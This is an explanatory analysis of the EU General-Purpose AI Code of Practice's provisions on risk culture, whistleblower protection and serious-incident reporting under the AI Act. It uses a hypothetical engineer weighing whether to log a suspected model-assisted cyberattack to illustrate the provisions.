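# Risk culture and raising concerns in the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

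## The AI Act's incident duty and the voluntary Code

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that make general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025 to help those companies meet their obligations under the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the EU's general law on AI. Companies that sign its Safety and Security chapter commit, among other things, to promoting a healthy "risk culture", meaning the shared habits and incentives that shape how their people notice, discuss and act on risk. The AI Act does not mention risk culture, but it imposes a binding duty to report serious incidents, which gives companies a separate reason to care about what their staff put in writing.

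Suppose an engineer at one of these companies is reading logs after a break-in at a customer's network. Some of the attacker's code looks as though the company's own model produced it after a safeguard failed, but she isn't sure. She could open a ticket, which leaves a dated record of what the company knew. She could also mention it to her manager over lunch, or ask the legal department whether to write anything down. If she opens a ticket, the company may have to report to a regulator within days if she is right, and somebody may have to explain the ticket a few years later even if she is wrong.

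### Which models, and which incidents

The reporting duty binds only providers of models "with systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 3* ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches many people or because of its actual or foreseeable effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

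The legislature used training compute as a proxy for capability, which nobody can measure directly. The law presumes systemic risk once a developer has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train a model. A less capable model can also be classed as having systemic risk if it has a significant impact on the internal market for other reasons, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). A provider whose model meets the capability condition must notify the Commission within two weeks, according to Article 52 as reproduced in *Chapter V*, from the law firm Hannes Snellman's edition of the Act.

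The experts who drafted the Safety and Security chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would come under the systemic-risk obligations, according to their statement accompanying *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text by the non-profit Future of Life Institute. They also warned that the computing threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years, and they urged the Commission to update it.

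Article 55(1)(c), as worded in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, requires providers to "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They must report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and where appropriate to national authorities. The Act does not define "undue delay", but the Code sets deadlines ranging from two to fifteen days.

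For engineers, the important part of the duty is to document serious incidents. On the Act's plain wording, a provider that recognises a serious incident and keeps no record of it is in breach, even if it later reports the incident. The model does not have to be on sale when the incident happens, because Recital 115, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, covers incidents that arise from "the development or use of the model".

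But which incidents are serious? Under Article 3(49), a malfunction of an AI system, or another incident involving one, counts as serious if it results, directly or indirectly, in at least one of four harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that exist to protect fundamental rights;
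- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act's definition doesn't list security breaches, so the break-in the engineer is looking at would count only if it led to one of the four harms. It would clearly count if it shut down a hospital's systems and a patient was harmed as a result. If it exposed personal data, one could argue that it counts because it infringed obligations under EU data-protection law that protect a fundamental right. If the attackers only looked around and left, the break-in probably falls outside the definition.

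The Code complicates this further by giving "a serious cybersecurity breach" its own reporting deadline, which suggests that signatories should report one. But under the chapter's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail where the two conflict. The Act's definition of a serious incident also refers to an AI system, meaning a finished product or service, while Article 55 binds the maker of the underlying model. Official guidance could settle some of this, but the European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on serious incidents, published in September 2025, expressly left out the duty on general-purpose models. Competent lawyers could therefore reasonably disagree, and the engineer has to decide whether to open the ticket before she has their advice.

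### How the Code came about and who signed it

The AI Office organised the drafting of the Code and appointed 13 independent experts, most with backgrounds in computer science or AI governance, to chair working groups and write the text. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening plenary in the autumn of 2024. The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, took comments on each, and delivered the final version in July 2025, about two months after the statutory deadline.

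Model providers had privileged access to the chairs through dedicated workshops, while most other participants met the chairs in plenary sessions where few people could speak. There is a reasonable case for this, since the obligations bind only the providers and only they can sign. The chairs could adopt rules without consensus, but they needed the providers' signatures, so it seems fair to read the final text as roughly the most that the large developers would accept.

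As of September 2026, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies as signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Safety and Security chapter has little practical effect on most of the smaller signatories, because it concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only that chapter, so it has made the same commitments on risk culture and incidents as OpenAI and Anthropic. It has to show by other means that it complies with the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

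Meta had already announced that it would not sign the Code when CSET (2025), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, described it in July 2025, and Meta does not appear on the Commission's list of signatories. The Act still applies to companies that refuse the Code. If Meta places a model with systemic risk on the EU market, Article 55(1)(c) binds it just as it binds Google, but Meta has not made the Code's promises about risk culture.

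### What a signature changes

Under Article 55(2), providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate that they meet their obligations until the EU publishes a harmonised standard (a formal technical standard that the Commission has requested). Providers that follow neither a code nor a standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. In August 2025, the Commission and the AI Board, made up of member state representatives, confirmed that the Code is adequate for demonstrating compliance. The Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. It has also said that it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, while companies that have not signed may face more requests for information.

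Following the Code gives a company less legal protection than some early commentary suggested. CSET described the benefit as a "presumption of conformity", under which regulators assume that a company following the Code complies with the Act, but Article 55(2) reserves that presumption for harmonised standards. A code is only a way to demonstrate compliance, and the Code itself states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of it. A signatory that has followed every measure could still, in principle, lose a dispute with the Commission over whether it reported an incident in time.

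When the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account the commitments a provider has made in a code of practice, alongside the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, according to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 101*. The provision does not specify whether those commitments should raise or lower the fine. The Commission has indicated that it may treat commitments a company has carried out as a mitigating factor, which is the natural reading. It might also treat it as an aggravating factor if a company promised a healthy risk culture and then suppressed a warning, but this is speculation, as no such case has been decided.

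Article 101 provides no fine specifically for breaking the Code. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the Act, that withholds requested documents or supplies misleading information, that fails to carry out measures the Commission has requested, or that refuses access to a model for evaluation. Having staff who are afraid to speak would not alone expose a signatory to a fine. It would weaken the signatory's claim to be following the Code, which is its easiest way of proving that it manages systemic risk as Article 55 requires. That is a real consequence, but a much less direct one than the fine it could face for failing to report a serious incident.

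### Dates, fines and the 2026 amendments

The obligations, including the incident duty, have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Its powers to request information, demand access to models and impose fines began on 2 August 2026, and providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

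That threat is a fine of up to 3% of a provider's total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is the higher one for providers with turnover above EUR 500 million, so a company that turns over EUR 20 billion could be fined up to EUR 600 million. The Commission must keep any fine proportionate, and a first late report would presumably attract far less than the maximum, but legal departments will still plan for fines of this size.

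The EU amended the Act six days before enforcement began. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the main obligations for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those in recruitment or medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not postpone incident reporting for general-purpose models. Article 3(49), Article 55 and Article 101 are unchanged, as is the start date for general-purpose models.

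Two of its changes bear on the Code. The earlier version of Article 56(6), also available on the Future of Life Institute's website, allowed the Commission to approve a code through an implementing act and give it "general validity within the Union". Lawyers were unsure what general validity would mean in practice, but on one reading every provider, signatory or not, would have had to show compliance by the code's rules. CSET expected the Commission to use this power. The legislature has now deleted it, which removes one way the promises on risk culture might have come to apply to a company like Meta.

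The second change is that the AI Office now also supervises most AI *systems* that a company builds on its own model, which would ordinarily include a chatbot that runs on its maker's model. The Commission already had exclusive competence over general-purpose models, as the Council of the European Union (2026) notes in the preamble to the Omnibus. When the Office's officials inspect premises in the EU over such a system, they may examine records in any medium and ask staff for oral or written explanations. The Office can also order a company to retain documents. These powers do not extend to the models themselves, for which the Commission has separate powers to request documents and run evaluations. But an engineer's ticket about a breach will often concern both the chatbot and the model it runs on.

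### Legal filtering, just culture and the question between them

*Legal filtering* means routing, rewording, delaying or not recording internal warnings to limit the company's legal exposure. The engineer's company might have a standing instruction to phone counsel before opening any ticket about the model's role in an attack, or someone might change "our model wrote this" to "origin under review". Legal filtering need not involve lying, and some of it is lawful and sensible, because a company is entitled to legal advice before it tells a regulator something that may be false. It becomes harmful when a warning loses so much detail that the people who could fix the problem never properly understand it.

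*Just culture* is a rule or practice under which an employer or regulator does not punish people for honest errors that they report, but does punish gross negligence and wilful misconduct. It is best known from aviation. Suppose the engineer herself had misconfigured the safeguard that failed. Under a just culture, she can say so without losing her job, and the company learns how the failure happened. But even if she were completely immune from punishment, the lawyers could still protect the company by reducing her ticket to two harmless sentences.

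It is unclear whether voluntary commitments on culture can offset the incentive to stay silent that a binding duty creates. A company can be fined for missing a report but not, at least directly, for having employees who are afraid to raise concerns. However, the duty also gives companies a reason to keep written warnings. Article 55(1)(c) requires documentation as well as reporting, so a company that discourages such warnings risks infringing it if the incident turns out to be serious and someone eventually finds out. Few people have addressed this problem for the Code specifically, so much of the case on either side rests on the wording of the commitments and the experience of other industries. Much depends on whether a company is more afraid of creating a record or of lacking one later, in the first hours after an incident when nobody yet knows whether it meets the definition.

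## What the Code says on responsibility, risk culture and raising concerns

In Commitment 8 of the Safety and Security chapter, signatories promise to define who is responsible for systemic risk, give those people appropriate resources, and promote a healthy risk culture. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out each promise in its own numbered "measure" and bases all three on Article 55(1) of the AI Act, which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risk. The measures differ a lot in how firmly they bind. The measure on responsibilities describes in detail what a company can do to satisfy it. The risk culture measure, which matters most to an engineer deciding whether to raise a concern, has only one binding sentence, followed by seven examples.

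### Who is responsible

Measure 8.1 names four responsibilities, and for each it describes an arrangement that would be good enough for a large company:

| Responsibility | What it involves | Arrangement that would satisfy the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or a suitable independent body |
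| Ownership | Managing the risks themselves and the response to serious incidents | Executives who also run the work that creates the risk, such as the head of research or product, with operational managers under them |
| Support and monitoring | Supporting and checking the risk work, including conducting risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research, product or similar work |
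| Assurance | Giving the board or an independent body assurance about whether the risk work is adequate | Someone such as a head of internal audit, with an internal audit function or equivalent, and outside auditors where appropriate |

Signatories must spread these responsibilities over five levels of the organisation: the board or another body that supervises management, the executives, the operational teams and, where the company has them, internal and external auditors. They can do this in whatever way suits their structure, but a signatory that adopts all four arrangements in the table, as appropriate for the risks of its models, is presumed under the chapter to have fulfilled the measure. A company that organises itself differently has to persuade the AI Office that its arrangement works. In smaller companies, a single board member can take on the oversight, and periodic reviews by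 the board can replace an internal audit function.

Companies commonly give ownership of a risk to the executive who creates it. The head of product, for example, usually knows the product best and can change it fastest. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* named the "Three Lines" model of the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body. In that model, the managers who run the business are the first line, a separate risk function that supports and challenges them is the second, and internal audit is the third. The final text no longer names the model but keeps its structure.

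Under this arrangement, the executive who manages the response to a serious incident may be the same one whose launch the engineer's ticket threatens. The risk executive is supposed to counterbalance that, but Measure 8.1 requires only that the holder of that role not also run research, product or another business activity that may produce systemic risk. A company could therefore ask its general counsel to monitor systemic risk and still benefit from the presumption, provided that the general counsel belonged to its executive management. Samwald and colleagues give a chief risk officer as an example, so they probably didn't have this in mind, but the wording doesn't rule it out. The measure also doesn't specify whether lawyers may see a warning before the risk staff do.

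The AI Office can at least check on paper who is responsible for what. Each signatory must describe these responsibilities in its Framework, the document that sets out how it manages systemic risk, and give the Office unredacted access to it within five business days of approving the Framework.

### What resources they get

Measure 8.2 requires signatories to ensure that their management bodies oversee the allocation of resources to the people with these responsibilities. The resources must be appropriate for the risks and include staff, money, computing power and "access to information and knowledge". The measure contains no figures, so it would be hard to show that a company had broken it by hiring too few safety engineers.

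The item on access to information matters more for legal filtering. All four kinds of resource seem compulsory, because the measure uses the words "will include" and the chapter's glossary defines "including" and its grammatical variants as introducing a minimum. If a company sends every warning about its model to outside counsel and its chief risk officer never sees them, the company would struggle to argue that it gives the officer appropriate access to information.

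This argument is an inference from the wording, but the line on information is probably the strongest text in Commitment 8 against legal filtering. However, it only concerns access to information that the company already has in some usable form, and it doesn't require anyone to write a warning down. If the engineer mentions her suspicion over lunch and her manager forgets it, the measure doesn't clearly entitle the risk officer to hear about it.

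The second draft was more specific about the board. Under one of its performance indicators, the directors who oversee risk would have received at least all the information that the company documents to provide to the AI Office or national authorities on request. The final text sets no such minimum.

### What a healthy risk culture involves

The binding sentence of Measure 8.3 requires Signatories to promote a healthy risk culture and to take appropriate measures to ensure that the people with responsibilities under Measure 8.1 "take a reasoned and balanced approach to systemic risk".

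The glossary does not define "healthy", "risk culture", "reasoned" or "balanced", but it defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practices, the state of the art or something more innovative. That gives the AI Office some basis for objecting to a token effort, such as a poster in the canteen. "Balanced" is harder to pin down. It could support a risk officer's objection to a rushed launch or a lawyer's request to review an alarming ticket before it circulates.

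Seven "examples of indicators" of a healthy risk culture follow the binding sentence. In paraphrase, they are:

1. The leadership sets the tone, for example by clearly communicating the company's Framework to staff.
2. The company allows clear communication and challenge of decisions about systemic risk.
3. Incentives discourage excessive risk-taking, and staff who assess or mitigate systemic risk are independent enough to do so without bias.
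4. Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risk, know the channels for doing so and understand the Framework.
5. Staff actively use internal reporting channels, and the company acts appropriately on their reports.
6. The company informs workers every year of its whistleblower protection policy and makes the policy readily available, for example on its website.
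7. The company does not retaliate against people who publish information about systemic risks or provide it to competent authorities.

The item on leadership is easy to satisfy, since a chief executive can explain a Framework at a staff meeting in an hour. Measure 8.3 resembles the guidance on risk culture in banking supervision, where "tone from the top" is a stock phrase.

The item on challenge concerns decisions. It clearly covers an engineer who argues at a launch meeting that a model isn't ready. It is less clear that it covers an engineer who reports something strange in the logs, because nobody has yet made a decision for her to challenge. If her manager then decided not to investigate, she would have a decision to challenge.

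The promise of independence in the item on incentives covers only staff involved in assessing and mitigating systemic risk. A company would do badly on this item if, for example, the team that tests a model reported to an executive whose bonus depended on releasing the model by June. The item might not protect a product engineer who finds a problem by accident.

The items on surveys and reporting channels are the most demanding, because they depend on how staff feel and act, and a company can't satisfy them just by writing a policy. The requirement that staff "actively" use the channels is sensible, since a lack of reports can mean either that nothing is wrong or that staff are afraid to report. But the measure does not specify how often a company should run a survey, who should run it or what share of staff should feel comfortable.

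Neither item would detect whether warnings lose their detail as they are passed on. Suppose a company receives a hundred internal reports a year and acts on all of them, but its lawyers remove the technical specifics before anyone else reads them. Staff may still feel comfortable using the channel, and the usage figures will look excellent. The phrase "acted upon appropriately" could cover this case if the missing detail led to a poor response, but someone would have to compare the original reports with the edited versions to find out.

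The item on the whistleblower policy requires the company to tell staff about the policy but sets no standard for its contents. A company that informs staff of a weak policy would therefore do better on this item than one that fails to tell them about a strong policy.

None of the seven items contains a just-culture rule, so the list doesn't assure the engineer of lenient treatment if the mistake was her own. The survey item comes closest, because staff who expect punishment for admitting mistakes are unlikely to say they feel comfortable raising concerns.

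### How binding the seven examples are

Under Measure 8.3, a signatory does not commit to doing all seven things. The drafters introduced the list with "examples", whereas in Measures 8.1 and 8.2 they used forms of "including", which the glossary treats as a minimum. They also joined the items with "and/or", so a company could point to only some of them. A company is presumed to fulfil Measure 8.1 if it adopts the arrangements listed there, but Measure 8.3 has no such presumption.

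Because there is no presumption, a company that fails on one of the seven indicators has not necessarily broken the measure. The AI Office can also conclude from other evidence that a company's culture is unhealthy, even if the company meets all seven.

A signatory that dismissed an employee for going to the AI Office could argue that it did well on the other six indicators and that non-retaliation was only an example. That argument seems weak. In the chapter's recitals, signatories recognise the importance of "purposive interpretation", which means reading the commitments in light of their aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. It is hard to see how a company can promote a healthy risk culture while dismissing people who tell the regulator about risks. Still, without a plain promise not to retaliate, the Office would have to base its case on a general sentence about culture, and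 the company could dispute every step.

The Office could also make the examples firmer over time. Under the recitals, signatories must read the chapter in line with any guidance the Office issues on the AI Act. For instance, guidance stating that regular anonymous surveys are normally necessary would make it harder for a signatory to explain why it had never run one.

Samwald and colleagues classify all of Commitment 8 as a "governance mitigation", which brings it under the chapter's general documentation rules. A signatory must keep track of the processes, measures and key decisions that form part of its risk mitigation, so that it can show the Office on request that it is following the chapter. It doesn't have to keep these records in one place. The rule clearly covers a whistleblower policy and a decision to change how staff report concerns. It is less clear whether it covers the raw results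 of a staff survey.

This is a smaller version of the engineer's problem with her ticket. If a company surveys its staff and finds that a third of them are afraid to speak, it has created a document that a regulator may later ask for and that wouldn't exist without the survey. The measure somewhat encourages companies to run a survey, because good results would be useful evidence of compliance, but a company that suspects the results would be bad has a reason not to.

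A signatory can bind itself more tightly through its Framework, which must describe its mitigation measures at a high level. These presumably include whatever it does about risk culture. At least once a year, the signatory must assess whether it has followed the Framework, including any instances in which it did not and why. The Code does not require companies to promise that they will not penalise staff for internal warnings, but if a company wrote that promise into its Framework, any breach would belong in the assessment.

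### Whom the non-retaliation item protects

The seventh example is the most detailed item on the list, and it is generous in several respects. It covers "any person" with information acquired through work-related activities for the signatory, which would include current staff, contractors and probably former employees. It rules out direct or indirect retaliation "in any form", such as dismissal, demotion, legal action, negative evaluations and hostile work environments. Including legal action is useful because a company can still use a lawsuit to intimidate a former employee it can no longer dismiss.

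The item also covers information about systemic risks from the company's models when the information reveals no breach of the law, since a model can be dangerous without anyone having broken a rule. It therefore goes further than the Whistleblower Directive, which protects people who report breaches of EU law. The person can turn out to be wrong, as long as she has "reasonable grounds" to believe that the information is true. The engineer would meet this test more easily by reporting what the logs contain than by asserting that the model caused the break-in, which she only suspects.

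But the item protects only people who publish the information or provide it to competent authorities. It doesn't mention people who take a concern to their manager, the risk officer or the board. If the engineer opens a ticket and receives a poor performance review for it, the review is the kind of "negative evaluation" the item describes, but the item doesn't apply because her warning stayed inside the company.

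Protection for internal warnings therefore depends on the items about challenge, surveys and reporting channels. These describe an organisation in which people speak up freely, but none forbids punishing someone for it. The AI Office could still argue that a company that punishes internal warnings will have frightened staff and little-used channels, and so fails to promote a healthy risk culture. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on a pattern of behaviour, and one bad review given to one engineer may not amount to a pattern. The engineer may have separate protection under employment law or the Whistleblower Directive, whose obligations Measure 8.3 expressly leaves intact.

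This gap is at odds with the rest of Commitment 8. The risk executive and the auditors under Measure 8.1 can only do their jobs if staff tell them the truth, and the company may also rely on outside auditors for assurance. None of these people is a competent authority, so the seventh item would give an engineer who spoke candidly to an external auditor no more protection than one who spoke to her manager. In the second draft, the drafters had at least wanted external model testers to have guarantees against retaliation.

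Most serious problems are discovered inside a company before anyone outside hears of them. If staff can safely raise them there, few will need to go to the authorities. The Code's most explicit protection applies once someone has given up on the internal route or decided to bypass it. That is late for legal filtering, which happens entirely inside the company.

It is also unclear whether the item covers a complaint about filtering itself. Suppose the engineer tells the AI Office that a lawyer asked her to replace "our model wrote this" with "origin under review". Her information concerns the company's conduct, whereas the item covers information about systemic risks stemming from its models. Read in light of the item's purpose, her complaint should count, since nobody can assess a risk properly from altered records, but a company's lawyers could reasonably argue the opposite. She would be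 better protected if she also gave the Office the original finding about the model.

### Whether "publishing" covers going to the press

It is also unclear whether the item protects people who make information public. It covers "any person publishing or providing information", and the words "to competent authorities" come later in the same phrase. If those words apply only to "providing", the item also protects someone who posts her findings online or gives them to a newspaper. If they apply to both verbs, it protects only people who disclose information to authorities.

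The first reading fits the language better. People don't normally publish things to a regulator, and "providing" already covers every way of handing over information. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) used only "providing", so someone added "publishing" later, presumably for a reason.

However, the recitals preserve confidentiality obligations, including commercial ones, to the extent that EU law requires, which is hard to reconcile with a general licence to publish what one learned at work. It would also be surprising if companies that guard their technical secrets closely had agreed to such a licence through one participle in an example, when the drafters could have stated plainly that disclosures to the press were protected.

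The wording slightly favours public disclosure, but an engineer would be unwise to rely on it. If she gave her findings to a journalist and the company sued her, she would be depending on an ambiguous word in an example of an indicator, in a voluntary code that her employer, but not she, had signed.

### How the clauses changed from draft to draft

The provisions on risk culture and on whistleblowing started out separately. Over successive drafts, the promise to promote a healthy risk culture became firmer, while the protection for people who speak up became a smaller and less certain part of the text.

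According to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code*, the first draft of November 2024 already called for companies to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, "with protections in place for whistleblowing". These protections appear to have been a separate measure, since the drafters presented the whistleblowing commitment in their second draft as a revision of an earlier one.

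The second draft followed in December 2024 and dealt with risk culture in a single sentence, which only "encouraged" signatories to promote it. The incentives it suggested included rewards for cautious behaviour and for "internal flagging of risks". The incentives item in the final Code aims to discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessment, but does not mention people who flag risks.

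The second draft had a separate commitment on whistleblowing, Commitment 18, directly after the one on serious incidents. Signatories with more than 50 employees would have committed to setting up whistleblowing channels and protections in line with the Whistleblower Directive. The European Commission's text listed the main obligations: secure and confidential internal channels, an impartial person or department to acknowledge reports within seven days and give feedback within three months, proper records, and protection from all forms of retaliation. Signatories would also have told staff about any whistleblowing mailbox that the AI Office set up.

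Much of this repeated existing law, so its legal effect might have been modest. The list of "potential" performance indicators that came with it was more interesting. It included an anonymous mechanism specifically for concerns about models with systemic risk, a record of the AI-related reports the company had received, sorted by type of concern, and a record of how long the company took to respond and act. These records would have made legal filtering somewhat easier to detect. If staff had sent in thirty reports about safeguards and the company had acted on none of them, the AI Office could have asked why. The drafters described all the indicators as preliminary, and a company could still have edited the reports. Even so, the final Code requires nothing as concrete for internal warnings.

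In the second draft, the drafters explained that they had added voluntary governance measures, including on risk culture, because stakeholders had suggested them. They also reported that various stakeholders wanted the Code to restate the Directive's most important obligations on whistleblowing, and said that the draft now included language to encourage smaller companies to adopt a reduced version of the protections. They did not name the stakeholders. The feedback form for the first draft, the EU AI Office's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), promised participants confidentiality, so outsiders can't easily tell who asked for which change.

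The third draft, of March 2025, made promoting a healthy risk culture a commitment, where signatories had previously only been encouraged to do so. It also replaced the long whistleblowing commitment with a short one on non-retaliation, Commitment II.13. Signatories would not retaliate against any worker who gave information about systemic risks to the AI Office or, as appropriate, to national authorities. At least once a year, they would tell workers about an AI Office mailbox for such information, if one existed.

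This new commitment no longer spelled out the Directive's rules on internal channels, but it covered information about risks whether or not anyone had broken the law, and it contained a direct promise not to retaliate. The chairs explained the changes in general terms in their introduction, saying they had focused on streamlining the structure and clarifying and simplifying the text. They had also removed the performance indicators and "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead, and they told readers not to expect indicators in the final version.

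The final text of July 2025 cut the number of safety and security commitments from 16 to 10. Commitment II.13, which banned retaliation, became the seventh example in Measure 8.3, so companies were no longer committing to the ban itself. The description of retaliation grew longer, and "any worker" became "any person". The final text also dropped the annual notice about the AI Office's mailbox. Its annual notice concerns the company's own whistleblower policy, so an employee who reads only that notice may not learn that she can write to the AI Office.

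The chairs did not explain this change in the statement they issued with the final text, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces. They mentioned "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" in the drafting overall. One possible constraint is the Code's legal basis. The second draft based its whistleblowing commitment on Article 87 of the Act, which applies the Whistleblower Directive to infringements of the Act. The final Code serves to demonstrate compliance with Articles 53 and 55, and mentions Article 87 only in a recital. That would explain why the drafters stopped restating the Directive. It explains less well why they demoted the ban on retaliation, since they evidently thought Article 55 could support a commitment on risk culture, and a ban on retaliation is at least as specific. Pressure from the companies could also explain the change, but the published statement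 does not confirm this.

The chairs acknowledged that EU law still falls short on systemic risk, citing whistleblower protection as an example, and recommended that the AI Office set up a dedicated channel for AI-related disclosures. The channel should allow anonymous communication and give people who use it the same rights as those who report through national channels, including response deadlines, options for public disclosure and clarity about trade secrets. This would help an engineer who had already decided to go to the regulator, but would do little for one who only wanted to raise a concern within the company.

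## What the Code says on tracking and reporting serious incidents

Commitment 9 covers what a company does after something goes wrong. It is much more specific than the promise of a healthy risk culture, since it sets deadlines in days, lists the information required and gives a minimum period for keeping records. Signatories also commit to resourcing this work according to the severity of the incident and the degree of their model's involvement. None of the commitment's four measures mentions staff who raise concerns, although much of the information would presumably come from people like the engineer.

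### Where signatories must look for incidents

Under Measure 9.1, signatories will "consider" the monitoring methods that another measure lists as examples. These include collecting user feedback, providing anonymous reporting channels, paying outsiders who find flaws, searching known malware for signs of the model's use, and analysing logs of the model's inputs and outputs. This commitment is loose, because a company can consider a method and still reject it. Samwald and colleagues use firmer wording for two further tasks. Signatories will review outside sources such as police reports, the media, research papers and incident databases. They will also make it easier for users, customers and other third parties to report incidents, by telling them about any direct channels to the company or the authorities.

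These tasks mostly concern information from outside the company. The engineer reading logs is using one of the suggested methods, but the measure doesn't cover how her finding reaches the person who files the report. She depends on the internal channels in Measure 8.3 for that, and those are only an example of an indicator.

The customer whose network the attacker broke into may have no duty under the AI Act to tell the company that made the model. The Act requires businesses that use a high-risk AI system to inform its provider immediately of a serious incident, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. The Code can't impose such a duty on customers. If the customer says nothing and the break-in never reaches the news, the company may learn of its model's role only if one of its own staff notices.

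### What they must record, and for how long

Measure 9.2 lists nine kinds of information that signatories must track, document and report, at a minimum and to the best of their knowledge:

1. when the incident started and ended, at least approximately;
2. the harm and who suffered it;
3. the chain of events that led to the incident;
4. the model involved;
5. the material available that shows the model's involvement;
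6. what the company has done or intends to do in response;
7. what it recommends that the authorities do;
8. a root cause analysis, covering the model's outputs, the inputs behind them and any safeguards that failed or that someone circumvented;
9. patterns from monitoring that may be connected to the incident, such as data on near misses.

If a company doesn't yet have some of this information, it must say so in its report. The level of detail depends on how severe the incident was. The measure allows redactions only where other EU law requires them.

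The list doesn't include who first noticed the problem, when they noticed it or what their managers did about it. Suppose the engineer had warned in January that a safeguard was weak, nobody fixed it, and it failed in March. A candid root cause analysis would mention her warning. But a company could describe the inputs, outputs and failed safeguard accurately and leave the warning out, so the AI Office wouldn't learn that the company could have prevented the failure.

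The Commission published a reporting template for these incidents on 4 November 2025. Its fields follow the information listed in Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission said the template would promote consistent and transparent reporting and help providers keep their commitments under the Code, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025). Providers can also use it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55(1)(c), so a company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, could presumably use it too.

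Measure 9.4 requires signatories to keep all relevant information they gather under the commitment for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later. A company that automatically deletes staff chat messages after 90 days would need an exception for messages about an incident. It is less clear whether the company must keep a ticket about a suspected incident that turned out not to be one, because the commitment concerns information about serious incidents.

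A company that starts keeping records only once lawyers confirm that an incident is serious will probably start too late. In the recital on incident reporting, signatories recognise that relevant information is often dispersed and that a company may lose or overwrite it before learning of the incident. They therefore accept that they need processes for documenting it beforehand. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, likewise warns that key evidence will disappear without such processes.

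The Act's rules for high-risk systems protect evidence in one way that Commitment 9 does not. After a serious incident, the provider of a high-risk system must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The European Commission lists changes to log files and overwritten training data among the factors to consider. A signatory that finds a flaw in its model's safeguards should usually fix it at once, and nothing in Commitment 9 requires it to tell the AI Office first. It would be wise to keep a copy of the model as it was before the fix.

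### Deadlines, with a worked case

The deadline for the initial report depends on what the model's involvement led to, directly or indirectly:

| Harm | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) | 5 days |
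| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to mental or physical health, property or the environment, or an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

These are probably calendar days, since the drafters wrote "business days" elsewhere in the chapter. The deadlines apply "save in exceptional circumstances", which the chapter doesn't define. A company containing an attack might well invoke this exception, although the initial report is fairly short. It covers only the first seven items on the list, without the root cause analysis or the patterns from monitoring.

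Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an updated report at least every four weeks after the initial one. It must send a final report, with all nine items, within 60 days after the incident is resolved. An incident counts as resolved once the company has adopted measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks.

Suppose the engineer's company notices a serious cybersecurity breach, and its own model's part in it, on Wednesday 3 March 2027. If it uses all the time it has, the timetable looks like this:

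| Day | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 March | The company becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| 5 | 8 March | Initial report due |
| 33 | 5 April | Intermediate report due, four weeks after the initial one |
| 40 | 12 April | The company resolves the incident |
| 100 | 11 June | Final report due |

If the company had filed its initial report on day 2, the intermediate report would have been due on day 30. If the incident had remained unresolved, a second intermediate report would have followed on 3 May. The company must keep a ticket dated 3 March 2027 until at least March 2032.

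The AI Office might not see a root cause analysis until June, three months after the breach. Intermediate reports must include further information "as available", so a company that finished its analysis in March would have to include it in its April report. But the company decides in the first instance when the analysis is finished and when the incident is resolved. It can also report several similar incidents together if they occur within the reporting period and it meets the deadline for the first one.

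### What starts the clock

The reporting period starts when signatories "become aware of the involvement of their model in the incident". It is enough that they "suspect with reasonable likelihood" a causal link between the model and the harm, even without proof.

This works well when the company knows that an attacker used its model but isn't sure how much the model helped. It knows of the involvement and suspects the causal link, so it has five days to report. The engineer, however, isn't sure that the model was involved at all. She has seen code that looks like the model's work. A company could argue that suspecting its model's involvement is not the same as being aware of it, so the five days haven't started.

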